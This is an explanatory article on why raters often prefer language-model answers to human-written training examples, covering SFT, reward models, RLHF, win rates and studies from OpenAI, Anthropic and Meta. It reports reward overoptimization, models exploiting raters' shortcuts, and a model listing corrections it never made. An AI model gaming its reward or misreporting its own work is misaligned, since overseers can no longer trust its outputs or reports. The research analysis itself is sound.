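# Why Raters Often Prefer Language Model Answers to Human-Written Training Examples

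## How models learn from written answers and from choices between answers

A large language model is a program that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). It writes by drawing one token from those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Developers first train it on an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. This produces a pretrained or base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. A user who types "What is the capital of France?" may get back more questions, about Germany and Italy, as Lambert (2026) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

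To turn a base model into an assistant, developers have some people write answers for the model to imitate and others read answers the model has produced and pick the better one. Several teams, including the one behind Meta's Llama 2, found that the model's own answers were as good as the written ones or better. This is unexpected, since the model is supposed to learn from the written answers.

### Imitating a written answer

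Meta's report *Llama 2* (2023) includes a training prompt that asks for a poem to help the user remember the first ten chemical elements, with one line for each. The person who wrote the prompt also wrote the answer. The poem begins "Hydrogen comes first as element number one", and later lines link helium to balloons and lithium to batteries. A human-written training answer like this is called a demonstration, and its writer is called a demonstrator.

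Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce the poem token by token. At each position the model has the prompt and the demonstrator's text so far, and it assigns a probability to the token that the demonstrator in fact wrote next. Training pushes down a number, the loss:

loss = −Σ log P(next token | prompt, answer so far)

The loss is a sum over the tokens of the answer. A token that the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one that it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. Training adjusts the model's parameters in small steps to reduce the total, which makes the demonstrator's words more probable. Pretraining uses the same loss on different data, but SFT usually leaves out the prompt's tokens, so the model learns to write answers and not users' questions.

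The loss doesn't distinguish important changes to the poem from unimportant ones. It treats putting boron before beryllium, which defeats the poem's only purpose, the same as replacing "helping" with "assisting", which is harmless. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) named this as a weakness of imitation in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, for which they trained models to summarise Reddit posts. They added that the loss pushes a model to give some probability to every demonstration, including the bad ones.

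A lower loss also doesn't always mean that raters will like a model's answers better. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how OpenAI made InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They trained the model on their demonstrations for 16 passes. It had begun to overfit after one pass, as measured by its loss on demonstrations it had not seen, but raters liked its answers better after further passes.

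### Learning from a choice

Suppose the fine-tuned model now gets the same prompt and writes two poems, which differ because each token is drawn at random. Poem A has the elements in order, but its meter is uneven. Poem B has a smoother meter but swaps nitrogen and oxygen. A rater reads both and picks A. The rater can make this comparison without writing a poem.

Meta's raters wrote a prompt, received answers from two variants of the model, and had to choose one. They then rated how much better it was, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better" or unsure. At OpenAI, Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to rank four to nine answers at a time, which is quicker because a ranking of nine answers contains 36 comparisons.

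The method comes from work on simulated robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had non-experts choose between short stretches of a program's behaviour, and about an hour of a person's time was enough to train some new behaviours. A follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), also gave the program human play to imitate. According to the survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), that system relied on the assumption that human play was always preferable to the program's. That assumption later proved unreliable for written answers.

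Raters cannot read everything a model writes during training, so developers train a reward model to stand in for them. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score r. The usual version rests on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater picks one answer over another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(rater picks A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

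The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. For each comparison, training then pushes down

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

If the rater chose poem A and the two poems have equal scores, the predicted chance of that choice is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If A scores two points higher than B, the chance is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If A scores two points lower than B, the loss is 2.13, and training moves the scores towards the rater's choice.

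Only differences between scores matter, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Both OpenAI teams set it at the average score of the human-written texts, so a positive score means that the reward model scored a text above the average human-written one. Similarly, Lambert points out that a "chosen" answer is only better than the alternative it was compared with, and both may be wrong.

Many projects also discard how strongly a rater preferred an answer, collecting graded preferences and then reducing them to a plain win or loss. Meta's team kept the grades and required its reward model to put a larger gap between two answers' scores when the rater had seen a larger gap in quality. The team's results also show how uncertain close calls are. On helpfulness, the reward model picked the same answer as the rater in 81% of the pairs marked "significantly better", but in only 55% of the pairs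 at the bottom of the scale, where guessing would give 50%.

### Putting the score to use

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling. The language model writes n poems, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. This does not change the language model. For much of its project, Meta's team also fine-tuned the language model on the highest-scoring answers, using them the way SFT uses demonstrations.

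Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the model more directly. The model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty holds the model near its starting point. For a prompt x and an answer y, training maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β log [P_RLHF(y | x) / P_SFT(y | x)]

where β sets how strongly the penalty pulls. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for it. It keeps some variety in what the model writes, and it stops the model from drifting into text unlike anything the reward model saw in training. The danger there is that the score goes up while an actual rater would like the answer less.

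InstructGPT's training used these stages in order: SFT on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, reward model training on rankings of answers to 33,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts for which no human wrote or judged answers. Developers have since added stages, such as reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, but SFT still usually comes first.

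### What a win rate measures

To compare two sources of answers, researchers collect many comparisons and report one source's win rate, the share of comparisons it wins. In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) define this as the probability that the judge prefers the first source's answer, averaged over random draws of a prompt and an answer to it from each source. They prove that, with comparison data alone, some form of win rate is the only measure that respects both what the judge prefers and how often each answer occurs. The proof doesn't show that the judge has good taste, and the experimenter chooses the prompts, the opposing source and the judge.

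A model's win rate depends on what it is compared with. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT to the original GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3 had a few worked examples in its prompt. The study's main baseline was OpenAI's own SFT model, so its headline win rates do not measure how InstructGPT compares with a human writer. Combining win rates from separate comparisons is not a safe way to work that out either. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if source A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A must beat C about 78% of the time, but real raters' preferences may not fit this model.

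A plain win rate ignores how much better or worse one answer is than the other. If a model's answers are slightly more pleasant on 60 prompts and dangerously wrong on the other 40, its win rate is still 60%.

What the model learns also depends on who judges the answers. Ouyang and colleagues write that their procedure fits the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their raters and researchers. The instructions matter as much as the people. The same project told raters to put helpfulness first when it collected training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in its final evaluation. Stiennon and colleagues recall an earlier summarisation project whose raters thought the resulting summaries were good, while its researchers thought they were fairly poor.

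Raters also disagree with each other. InstructGPT's raters agreed on about 73% of comparisons. In a rough model where every pair has a truly better answer and each rater independently picks it with the same probability, 73% agreement implies that this probability is about 84%. A source that was better on every prompt would then have a win rate of about 84%, not 100%. This noise moves win rates towards 50%, so a win rate near 50% can mean that the answers are equally good or that raters can't tell which is better.

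A win rate of 50% means parity if every comparison has a winner or if a tie counts as half a win for each side. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) counts ties differently. It shows the judge each pair twice with the order swapped, discards contradictory verdicts, and divides wins by all remaining comparisons, including ties. With 30 wins for each side and 20 ties, two equally matched models would each have a win rate of 37.5%.

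### Which human text, and which model

"The model beat the humans" can describe quite different comparisons. The human answer may be a paid demonstration, like the poem about the elements. OpenAI's roughly 40 contractors wrote such answers after passing a screening test. The test's stated aim was to find people who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups and good at spotting harmful text, which are different skills from writing well.

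The human text may also come from the web. Stiennon and colleagues used the short summaries that Reddit users had attached to their own posts, and called them demonstrations. "Reference texts" is a better name, because nobody wrote them for a model to learn from. The Reddit users were also writing for people who had the whole post in front of them, whereas the raters judged how well each summary would serve someone who could not see the post.

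Finally, the human text may come from an expert who had time to write it well. If raters prefer a model's answer to that expert's, this is much stronger evidence of the model's ability than if they prefer it to a stranger's hasty summary.

The model's training matters just as much. If a model trained only with SFT reaches parity with its demonstrators, the result is puzzling, because the model has only learned to imitate them. If it has also had RLHF, or if best-of-n sampling has picked its answer, then raters' choices have already shaped what it submits, and a win over people who wrote one draft each is less surprising. Raters' preferences can have some influence even on an SFT model, as they did when OpenAI's team used the reward model's scores to decide which version of its SFT model to keep.

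### Three explanations and what they predict

Researchers have offered three main reasons why raters so often side with the model.

- **Weak writers:** the demonstrations were hurried, uneven or written by people without the right skills, so the model beat poor work.
- **Swayed raters:** raters reward length, tidy formatting and a confident tone, which models supply in quantity, more than they reward substance.
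- **The writing–judging gap:** people can recognise a better answer than they can write, so a model that learns from their choices can pass a model, or a person, limited to what they write.

Each explanation implies a different result when an experimenter changes one part of the comparison. The table gives the expected effect on the model's win rate against human text.

| Explanation | Writers improve | Both answers equally long | Raters more expert |
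|---|---|---|---|
| Weak writers | Falls, and drops below 50% if the writers are good enough | Little change | Holds or rises, as experts see the flaws in weak demonstrations |
| Swayed raters | Little change, unless the writers also add length and polish | Falls | Falls, as experts look past the surface |
| Writing–judging gap | Falls somewhat, but a model trained on choices keeps a lead | Little change | Holds, since the lead rests on real quality |

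The predictions are less clear-cut in practice. Hurried writers tend to write short answers, so length control, a statistical estimate of the win rate at equal length, may remove some real differences in quality as well as the effect of padding. It also doesn't adjust for formatting or tone. If more than one explanation holds in the same experiment, using better writers and controlling for length would each remove part of the model's lead.

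The writing–judging gap can help a model only if choices between answers are used in training it or selecting its answers. It should therefore give an advantage to models with RLHF or best-of-n sampling and very little to a model with SFT alone. If an SFT-only model matches the people it imitates, the cause must lie in the demonstrations, the raters, or the effect of imitating a large collection of uneven human writing.

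## The first measurements: summaries, researched answers and chat, 2020 to 2022

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used raters' choices to train a small OpenAI model to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. In an early case of raters strongly favouring a model over human-written text, they preferred its summaries to the human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. But the researchers thought something had gone wrong. The model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which it did 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news. Raters also preferred a text's first three sentences to the human summary 97% of the time on Reddit and 89% on news.

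The rating instructions help explain the copying. They told raters to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy but didn't mention copying, and a copied sentence is usually true. The researchers checked 30 summaries per dataset from each model. For the copying model, 26 were accurate on Reddit and 29 on news, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained by SFT. This doesn't explain why raters preferred copied sentences to what people had written. The researchers suspected that raters were taking a shortcut, since a rater who mostly checks whether the sentences come from the source can work quickly. They also called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same raters whose choices had trained it, because a high win rate may only mean that the model has learned their quirks.

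### Summaries of Reddit posts

Several of the same researchers tried again in 2020 and put much more work into hiring and training raters. According to OpenAI's blog post *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, they hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour, so nobody earned more by rushing. New raters went through paid training, in which they sometimes learned immediately which summary the researchers had picked and why. Those who were too slow or disagreed with the researchers too often did not advance past this round.

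The rating procedure also made it harder for raters to take shortcuts. Before seeing the post, raters wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which revealed ambiguities they might have missed if they had read the post first. They then compared the two summaries on a nine-point scale. The researchers answered raters' questions in a shared chat room, discussed disagreements with them over video calls and dismissed the raters who performed worst. Stiennon and colleagues report that, by the end, raters agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other.

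The human texts were the "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") summaries that Reddit users add to their own long posts. The team started with about 3 million posts and kept 123,169, well over half of which asked about relationships. It kept only summaries of 24 to 48 tokens (very roughly 18 to 36 words), partly because the shortest ones were usually poor. The model was therefore compared with amateur writing, but the researchers had already removed some of the worst summaries.

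The team first trained models on these summaries with SFT, then improved some of those models with RLHF, using a collection of comparisons that grew to about 65,000. Each model then summarised new posts, and raters chose between its summary and the poster's own. The RLHF model with 1.3 billion parameters won 61% of the time, while an SFT model ten times its size won only 43%. The RLHF model with 6.7 billion parameters won about 70%, or 65% after an adjustment for length.

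Even a much bigger model trained only by imitation therefore did slightly worse than the people it imitated. A second test gave similar results. Raters scored summaries from 1 to 7 for accuracy, coverage of the important points, coherence and overall quality. The 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model got a perfect overall score for 45% of its summaries, compared with 20% for the SFT model of the same size and 23% for the posters. The RLHF models scored higher than the SFT models on all four measures, with the largest gap in coverage.

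One of the study's examples suggests how a poster's own summary could lose to a model's. A 20-year-old asks for tips for his first ever date, a beach trip with a girl he met at a festival. He mentions in passing that he had a girlfriend for three years but that they never went on dates. His summary begins "First date after 3 years in a relationship", and someone who hasn't read the post would probably think he is newly single. The RLHF model wrote "Going on my first ever date tomorrow, cycling to the beach" and asked for tips on what to do and bring. Reddit readers could check the post itself, but the raters were judging summaries for a reader who wouldn't have it.

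The results also depended on how strongly training optimized for a high score. The team trained models with different penalties for drifting away from the SFT model. Moderate optimization improved the summaries, but as it grew stronger, raters liked them less and less, even though the reward model predicted they would like them more. In an example from the blog post, a 28-year-old asks whether he is too old to take up gymnastics, and one summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". The models that beat the posters were among the less strongly optimized ones.

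We can't infer much about people's ability to write summaries from a 61% or 70% win rate. The paper's abstract says that the models "significantly outperform" the human summaries, but OpenAI is more careful in its blog post, which says that the models have "likely not reached human-level performance" because the human summaries were not the best possible. The post adds that the best model summaries in the experiment on pushing harder had about the same predicted score as the 99th percentile of the Reddit summaries. By that measure, about one Reddit poster in a hundred wrote a summary at least as good.

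The study also lacks the most important comparison for judging the value of demonstrations. The raters spent thousands of hours choosing between summaries. Stiennon and colleagues write that a fair test would use an SFT model trained on high-quality demonstrations that took a similar amount of time to collect, but they could not afford it. The gap between 43% and 61% therefore reflects the difference between imitating strangers' Reddit posts and learning from carefully trained raters. It doesn't show that choices teach a model more than good demonstrations would, or that the model could beat a skilled writer who had read the raters' instructions.

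### News summaries that lost to the article's opening

The team also had its raters score summaries of news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, a standard dataset in summarisation research. The raters gave the reference texts an average of 5.54 out of 7, and the first three sentences of the article 6.23.

The three opening sentences scored higher partly because they were longer, averaging 475 characters to the references' 314. After a statistical adjustment to equal length, they would still have scored 5.68. The researchers were surprised, so they examined a sample of 143 articles themselves. In 20 of them, a rater had scored the opening sentences at least three points higher than the reference, while the reference had a lead that large in only seven. Of the 20 references that lost by that much, 13 left out a key point of the article and 10 contained facts that were not in it.

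The likely cause is that the references were the bullet-point "highlights" that news sites print with an article, whose writers often assumed that the reader had already seen the headline. The dataset doesn't include headlines, so a highlight that left the main news to the headline looked incomplete. A fact from outside the article looked made up. The bullet-point style shouldn't have lowered the references' ratings much, because the instructions told raters to care less about how smoothly the sentences ran. The researchers concluded that the raters had been reasonable and that using these highlights as reference summaries was a potential problem.

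This makes the 2019 results easier to interpret, since both projects used Reddit posts and the same kind of news articles. The newly trained raters gave poor ratings to summaries that copied a few sentences from a Reddit post, so the earlier raters' 97% preference for the opening of the post was probably due in large part to shortcuts. The 2020 team had also removed some of the weakest Reddit summaries, which would have helped the human-written summaries in the comparison. On news, the better-trained raters still preferred the opening sentences, and a check by the researchers supported that preference, so the weakness there was in the human-written summaries.

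In the news scores, one model also did better than the texts it imitated, without training on raters' choices. T5, a Google model with SFT on these highlights, scored 5.92, while the highlights scored 5.54. Length can't explain the difference, since T5's summaries averaged 316 characters and the highlights 314. T5 copied far more from the articles, with 69% of its adjacent word pairs following the source text, compared with 37% in the highlights. A model that is given only the article and stays close to its wording has less opportunity to add outside facts, which may be why T5 avoided some of the highlights' faults. OpenAI's own SFT model, trained on the same highlights, scored lower than they did, at 5.4.

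### Answers researched on the web

OpenAI's next project compared model answers with stronger human-written ones. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only web browser. At each step, the model reads a description of the current page and issues a command, such as to search, follow a link, scroll or quote a passage. Once it has collected enough quotations, it writes a roughly paragraph-long answer that cites them. Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

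This time the researchers paid people to write the answers. Demonstrators used an easier-to-use version of the same browser, with essentially the same information and commands as the model, and took about 15 minutes per answer. The researchers collected about 6,200 of these demonstrations and 21,500 comparisons from 56 contractors, most of whom had at least an undergraduate degree. The contractors worked for an hourly wage after a paid trial, and the five most active provided about half of the data. The researchers excluded Reddit and Quora, another question-and-answer site, from the search results so that the model could not just find an existing answer there.

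Raters read both answers and their references, judged how trustworthy the sources were, marked which claims had support, and then decided which answer was more useful overall. They were supposed to give the most weight to unsupported claims, followed by whether the answer dealt with the main question. The demonstrators' instructions stressed very similar criteria, so they knew roughly what the raters would look for, unlike the Reddit users in the summary study.

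The best model received supervised fine-tuning on the demonstrations and used best-of-n sampling with 64 attempts per question. Raters preferred its answers to the demonstrators' 56% of the time, with ties counting as half a win. In a separate test, new raters preferred its answers to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. For this test, the team removed the model's citations, which Reddit answers usually lack, and gave the raters much shorter instructions, hoping to get closer to ordinary users' judgement.

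Nakano and colleagues consider the 56% more meaningful. Both the model and the demonstrators cited sources, so raters could check their claims, whereas checking an answer without citations often takes expertise even with a search engine. The longer instructions also make it clearer what criteria raters used. In the Reddit test, raters could probably tell the two kinds of answer apart by their style, even without the citations. Some Reddit answers relied on links that raters were not allowed to open. The Reddit writers also had a different aim, because ELI5 users want original, simplified explanations rather than answers they could have looked up. Many questions there receive only a few low-effort replies.

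The answers to one randomly chosen question, about why we decided that certain words were "bad", show how different these opponents were. The model relied almost entirely on one public radio page. It explained that each word has its own history, and that bad words tend to involve things people avoid mentioning in public, such as bathroom functions, or insults about religion, skin colour, ability or gender. The demonstrator cited two sources, but began with how courts treat harmful speech and spent most of the answer on the history of a few racial slurs. The demonstrator's answer also repeated one source's claim that a racist comparison goes back "hundreds of centuries", with an example from 1854. The top Reddit answer recommended a podcast.

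The demonstrator clearly put effort into the answer but explained little about why people avoid swear words in general. The Reddit user put in hardly any effort. Beating an answer like the Reddit user's is much weaker evidence of quality than beating one like the demonstrator's, and the 69% win rate is an average over many Reddit answers, which may range from excellent explanations to podcast recommendations.

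In its announcement of WebGPT, OpenAI says the model's answers had "a similar level of factual accuracy" to the demonstrators' answers, and it credits human feedback for raters preferring the model's. But raters only had to check whether a claim was supported by a reliable source or was common knowledge, not whether it was true. The researchers point out that this rewards a model for finding sources that look convincing, even when they present the evidence one-sidedly. They also found that raters struggled to spot subtle fabrications.

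The model did worse on unfamiliar questions. On TruthfulQA, a set of short questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, 75% of its answers were true and 54% were both true and informative, which was below human performance. For example, when asked whether a wish made in a dream will succeed, it answered that the power of thought can make wishes come true. The model had reached the demonstrators' level on the kind of question it had trained on, but this result doesn't extend to questions chosen to be difficult.

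### Would experts have chosen differently?

A later study looked at what WebGPT's raters had paid attention to. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, hired 13 people with degrees and work experience in seven fields, from biology to law. The experts spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question, comparing pairs of answers and explaining their choices in a paragraph. The researchers analysed 50 of these explanations alongside 50 from WebGPT's raters.

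The experts brought up factual accuracy in 36 of their 50 explanations and WebGPT's raters in 20. Experts named completeness as a deciding factor 12 times and WebGPT's raters 6 times. WebGPT's raters more often based their choice on conciseness or specific detail, which are easier to judge without knowing the subject. Both groups cared most about whether an answer was easy to follow. The two groups were explaining judgments about different questions and different models, so some of the contrast may come from the answers rather than the judges.

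Even so, when the experts compared highly upvoted Reddit answers with answers from a version of GPT-3 that had no browser and no examples to follow, they preferred the model's answers 61.8% of the time. That figure is the average of the seven fields' percentages. It falls to about 59% if every question counts equally and to about 54% if every judgement does, because three historians made 45 of the 145 judgements and mostly preferred the human answers.

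The model won 90% of comparisons in economics and in law but only 24% in history, although the law figure comes from one expert and ten questions. The history questions were the longest and most complex, and the human answers to them were by far the longest, at an average of 356 words. Xu and colleagues attribute the model's poor result in history to the difficulty of the field. It could also be that the model lost where Reddit users had put the most effort into their answers, but the study can't separate the two explanations.

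### Chat replies by hired writers

The third study, from the AI company Anthropic, examined open-ended conversation rather than single tasks. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained 52-billion-parameter models on raters' choices between chat replies. One model learned from choices about both helpfulness and harmlessness, and another from choices about helpfulness alone.

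To compare the two models with people, the team hired writers on the freelancing site Upwork who had good reviews and had done successful writing work before. It showed them some examples and asked them to write nearly ideal conversations between a person and an assistant. The team then removed the final reply from each conversation and had each model write a replacement. Its usual raters ranked the three replies.

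Anthropic collected these writers' conversations to test the models, which had not learned from them. The project had no ordinary SFT stage with human-written answers. The team started from a model it had trained to behave as if its prompt always contained a few examples of good assistant behaviour, then went straight to RLHF. The comparison therefore can't show whether a model had surpassed the people who wrote its training examples.

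The researchers generated 17 replies from each model, ranked them with their reward model and submitted the median, the ninth best. This kept anyone from picking a flattering example, and it favored the models much less than WebGPT's method of taking the best of 64. It still gave the models a small advantage over the writers, because taking the median excluded a model's worst replies, while a writer's bad reply went straight to the raters.

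Raters preferred the helpful and harmless model to the writers 56% of the time (about 57% in the paper's introduction), and the model trained only for helpfulness 51% of the time. The researchers describe both models as roughly comparable to the writers. If every comparison were independent, it would take about 280 comparisons for 56% to be two standard errors above 50%, and about 10,000 for 51% to be. The order of the two models didn't match the team's other tests, which the researchers attribute to the writers' prompts being unlike the conversations that raters usually had.

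They also doubted that the test was hard enough. They thought many of the writers' prompts were "softball questions" that a model can easily do well on. After spending tens or hundreds of hours with these models, they thought they could come up with many questions that people would answer better. Elsewhere in the paper, for example, they asked whether five is greater than seven, and the model said yes. The conversations also seemed unrealistic to them, in that a real user wouldn't gain much from the answers. They expected a capable human assistant, working over chat without internet access, to be significantly more useful than the model.

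One of the softball questions asks for everything the assistant knows about fracking, including how it works. The writer starts by admitting that they don't know exactly how it works, then says that it causes pollution and earthquakes and gives a figure for accidents that the researchers call arguably misleading. The model's reply explains that fracking forces water and chemicals into the ground at high pressure to release oil, then mentions the jobs and lists the main environmental worries. The researchers think the model's reply may just be better, which seems right. The writers made up their own questions, so this one could have chosen a familiar topic, but the answer seems poorly informed despite the writer's good record as a freelancer.

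In another example, the writer asks about the origin of "gaol", the old spelling of "jail". The writer's own reply gives the origin as the Old French "gayole" and the Medieval Latin "gabiola". The model's reply gives "gaolie" and "gaolium", and adds that people still occasionally use the word for low-security prisons. The model's reply is fluent, confident and roughly right in outline, but according to Bai and colleagues it contains subtle mistakes that most readers would miss without looking them up.

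Anthropic's raters were unlikely to check facts. The company had told them that lying isn't helpful, but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and found that they often preferred replies with web links that didn't work. It had chosen many of them for how well they wrote in conversation with the models, not for how accurately they judged replies. They also agreed with the researchers only about 63% of the time. The researchers conclude from the "gaol" example that once a model's errors are subtle enough, raters stop penalising them and training no longer discourages them. Missed errors also affect the win rate, because raters in the final test can prefer a wrong answer to a correct one if they don't notice the mistake.

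In a third, less subtle example, the model is asked to correct a short text about a trip to the shops. It fixes the text properly, then lists the errors it supposedly found, including a confusion of "shop" with "shoppe" that wasn't in the original. A rater would be satisfied with this answer unless they read to the end and compared it with the original.

### Who wrote, who judged and which model answered

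| Comparison | Who wrote the human text | Who judged | Model tested | Model's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 2020 | Reddit users summarising their own posts | Contractors whom the researchers had trained closely | RLHF models | 61% (smaller model), about 70% (larger) |
| WebGPT against demonstrators, 2021 | Paid contractors with the same browser, about 15 minutes per answer | Contractors with detailed instructions and cited sources | SFT, then the best of 64 answers | 56% |
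| WebGPT against Reddit, 2021 | Reddit users with the highest-voted answer | New contractors with brief instructions | The same model, without its citations | 69% |
| Anthropic's chat replies, 2022 | Freelance writers answering their own prompts | Crowdworkers who did little fact-checking | RLHF models, the median of 17 replies | 56% and 51% |

The models' lead was largest over unpaid Reddit users and shrank to a few points over people paid by the researchers. This fits the idea that weak human writing explains much of the lead, but the evidence is limited because the task, the judges and the model usually changed along with the writers. WebGPT comes closest to a controlled comparison, since the same model answered in both tests. Its win rate was 69% against the Reddit users and 56% against the paid demonstrators, but the raters in the second test also had different instructions and could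 see citations.

In every comparison except WebGPT's against Reddit, the judges came from the same pool of people whose choices had trained the reward model, so the warning from 2019 still applies. The models were trained using thousands of examples of what raters in this pool liked, while the human writers had at most instructions and some samples. Part of a narrow win such as 56% could come from the models' closer fit to the judges' preferences.

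Raters' choices had also shaped all the winning models in the table, through RLHF or the selection of answers. Against the Reddit summaries, an SFT model ten times the size of the smaller RLHF model won only 43% of the time. T5 succeeded on news against highlights that were poor summaries. None of the three studies reports how a model trained with SFT alone compared with the paid demonstrators it had learned from.

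## What the Llama 2 team found and what it concluded

In July 2023, Meta released Llama 2, a family of models that anyone could download, including chat versions trained with SFT and then RLHF. During that work, the team compared a model trained only with SFT to the paid demonstrators whose answers it had learned from, which the earlier studies had not done. The check was small and informal, and *Llama 2* describes it in only two sentences, but it helped persuade the team to move most of its annotation effort from writing answers to choosing between them.

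### A check of 180 examples

The team began SFT with public collections of instructions and answers, but found that many lacked variety and quality, especially for conversation. It set aside millions of these examples, collected several thousand better ones through data vendors, and saw a notable improvement. It found that tens of thousands of examples were enough for a good result, and stopped at 27,540.

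The team had also noticed that demonstrations from different vendors could produce markedly different models, so it checked the quality of its data. Team members compared the demonstrators' answers with the SFT model's by hand on 180 examples. To their surprise, the model's answers were "often competitive" with the human-written ones, which suggested that the team could put more of its effort into collecting preference comparisons.

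The team doesn't define "competitive" or give a win rate, so "often competitive" could include ties and narrow losses, and it doesn't establish that anyone preferred the model's answers. The team doesn't mention hiding which answers came from the model or using raters from outside the project. It also doesn't say whether these 180 examples were in the model's training data. If they were, the model had already been trained on each human-written answer twice.

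A published win rate would have been imprecise anyway, because 180 comparisons give a margin of error of about seven percentage points. A measured 50% could come from a true rate anywhere between 43% and 57%.

If SFT worked perfectly, the model's answers would be exactly as varied and as good as the demonstrators', and the model would win half the time when one of its answers was compared with one of theirs. The model could therefore be "often competitive" without surpassing the demonstrators. It is still surprising that the model came so close to them after so few examples.

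The team saw something similar in safety training, where annotators wrote prompts meant to provoke harmful answers and then wrote safe answers to them. The model's safe answers were soon "often more detailed than what the average annotator writes", and after a few thousand demonstrations the team switched entirely to RLHF for safety. More detail isn't necessarily better, though, and safe answers were probably easy to learn because the guidelines asked for the same sequence each time: deal with any immediate danger, explain the risks, then add further information if possible. A model can repeat a pattern like this reliably, while a person may skip a step.

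### Scialom's stronger account

Thomas Scialom, who led this stage of training for Llama 2, gave a more dramatic account in a 2024 interview with the podcast Latent Space. He had a budget of millions of dollars for annotation. Training a model on choices between its own outputs at first seemed weird to him and not very robust. He planned to collect 100,000 more demonstrations, plus some comparisons because everyone else was using them. A few weeks into the project, the team compared the demonstrators' answers with the model's and found that "most of the time the model was better".

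Scialom first thought the annotators might be bad, but after looking into it he decided that the model was simply good. He didn't explain how he had checked, but the team's description of its hiring gives his conclusion some support. Applicants took four tests. The first covered grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, and in the last they wrote answers to at least six prompts, which the team graded. Content managers then reviewed the demonstrations, corrected small mistakes and rejected any answer that needed major changes.

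These checks make it unlikely that the demonstrators were careless or bad at English, but they don't show that the demonstrators knew much about their subjects or had enough time to write their best answer. The team doesn't report how long the demonstrators spent.

Scialom was probably describing the same check of 180 examples, although he didn't give a number. His "most of the time better" is a much stronger claim than the report's "often competitive", and the report's wording is safer to rely on. He was speaking from memory about a year later, and he recalled needing "like 10,000 examples" of human-written answers, well below the 27,540 in the report. He was also using the story to explain why RLHF works. But he was responsible for the annotation budget and saw the answers himself, so his account is evidence that the model did well.

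The difference between the two versions matters because a model that imitated its demonstrators perfectly would win 50% of comparisons with them. If the model was better most of the time, it had somehow learned to write better than its typical demonstrator while being trained to imitate demonstrators.

### The argument in "Beyond Human Supervision"

The team gives its explanation in a short passage with this title. Many of its members had initially preferred demonstrations because they offer a denser signal: a model can learn from every token of a written answer, whereas a comparison records only one choice. Reinforcement learning also had a reputation for being unstable. The team changed its mind when RLHF turned out to work well and to save time and money. Its argument has five steps:

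1. Even proficient annotators vary a lot in how they write.
2. SFT teaches the model to reproduce this whole range, including the badly written answers.
3. The best demonstrators set a ceiling on the model's performance.
4. Annotators are more consistent when they compare two answers than when they write one. A reward model trained on their choices quickly learns to give the worst answers low scores, and RLHF makes those answers rarer.
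5. People can judge writing that they couldn't have produced. If the model tries something that even the best demonstrators wouldn't have thought of, raters can still recognise that it is better.

The team compared the last step to judging art, which people can appreciate and criticise without being accomplished artists. Scialom says he is terrible at writing haiku, but if he sees two, he knows which one he prefers.

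Removing bad answers could make a model more reliable than its demonstrators without making its best answers better than theirs. To surpass the best demonstrators, the model also needs raters who can recognise writing better than their own. The analogies with art and haiku make it plausible that raters can do this, but they aren't evidence for it.

The team illustrates the removal of bad answers with a chart of reward model scores, which shift upwards from the SFT models to the RLHF models as the worst answers disappear. But RLHF is meant to raise these scores, so the chart mostly shows that the training worked. The team also had three annotators rate answers on a seven-point scale and found that the reward models' scores generally matched their ratings, which is somewhat reassuring.

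### Whether raters disagree less than writers

The argument relies heavily on the claim that people are more consistent when comparing answers than when writing them. The team reports no measurement of this and says only that it is "arguably" true.

The team measured how much raters agreed when three of them compared the same pair of answers for helpfulness. Its measure was Gwet's AC2, which equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, depending on which models the raters were comparing, and were lowest when the two models were about equally good.

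These figures show moderate agreement among raters, but there is no similar measure for writing to compare them with. To find out whether writing is less consistent, the team could have asked several demonstrators to answer the same prompts and had other people score the quality of the answers. Comparing only the wording would not be enough, because two demonstrators could write completely different poems about the chemical elements that are equally good, while raters who pick different poems disagree about which is better.

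The team's hiring process may also have made its annotators more consistent. One hiring test had 31 questions that asked applicants to grade or rank answers, and they passed only if they agreed with the team on more than 26. But consistent raters can share a bias, such as a preference for longer answers, and the reward model will then learn it too.

Comparing answers also got harder as the project went on. Newer models more often produced two good answers, so the share of pairs that raters marked as "negligibly better" or unsure rose sharply.

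### RLHF came after the check

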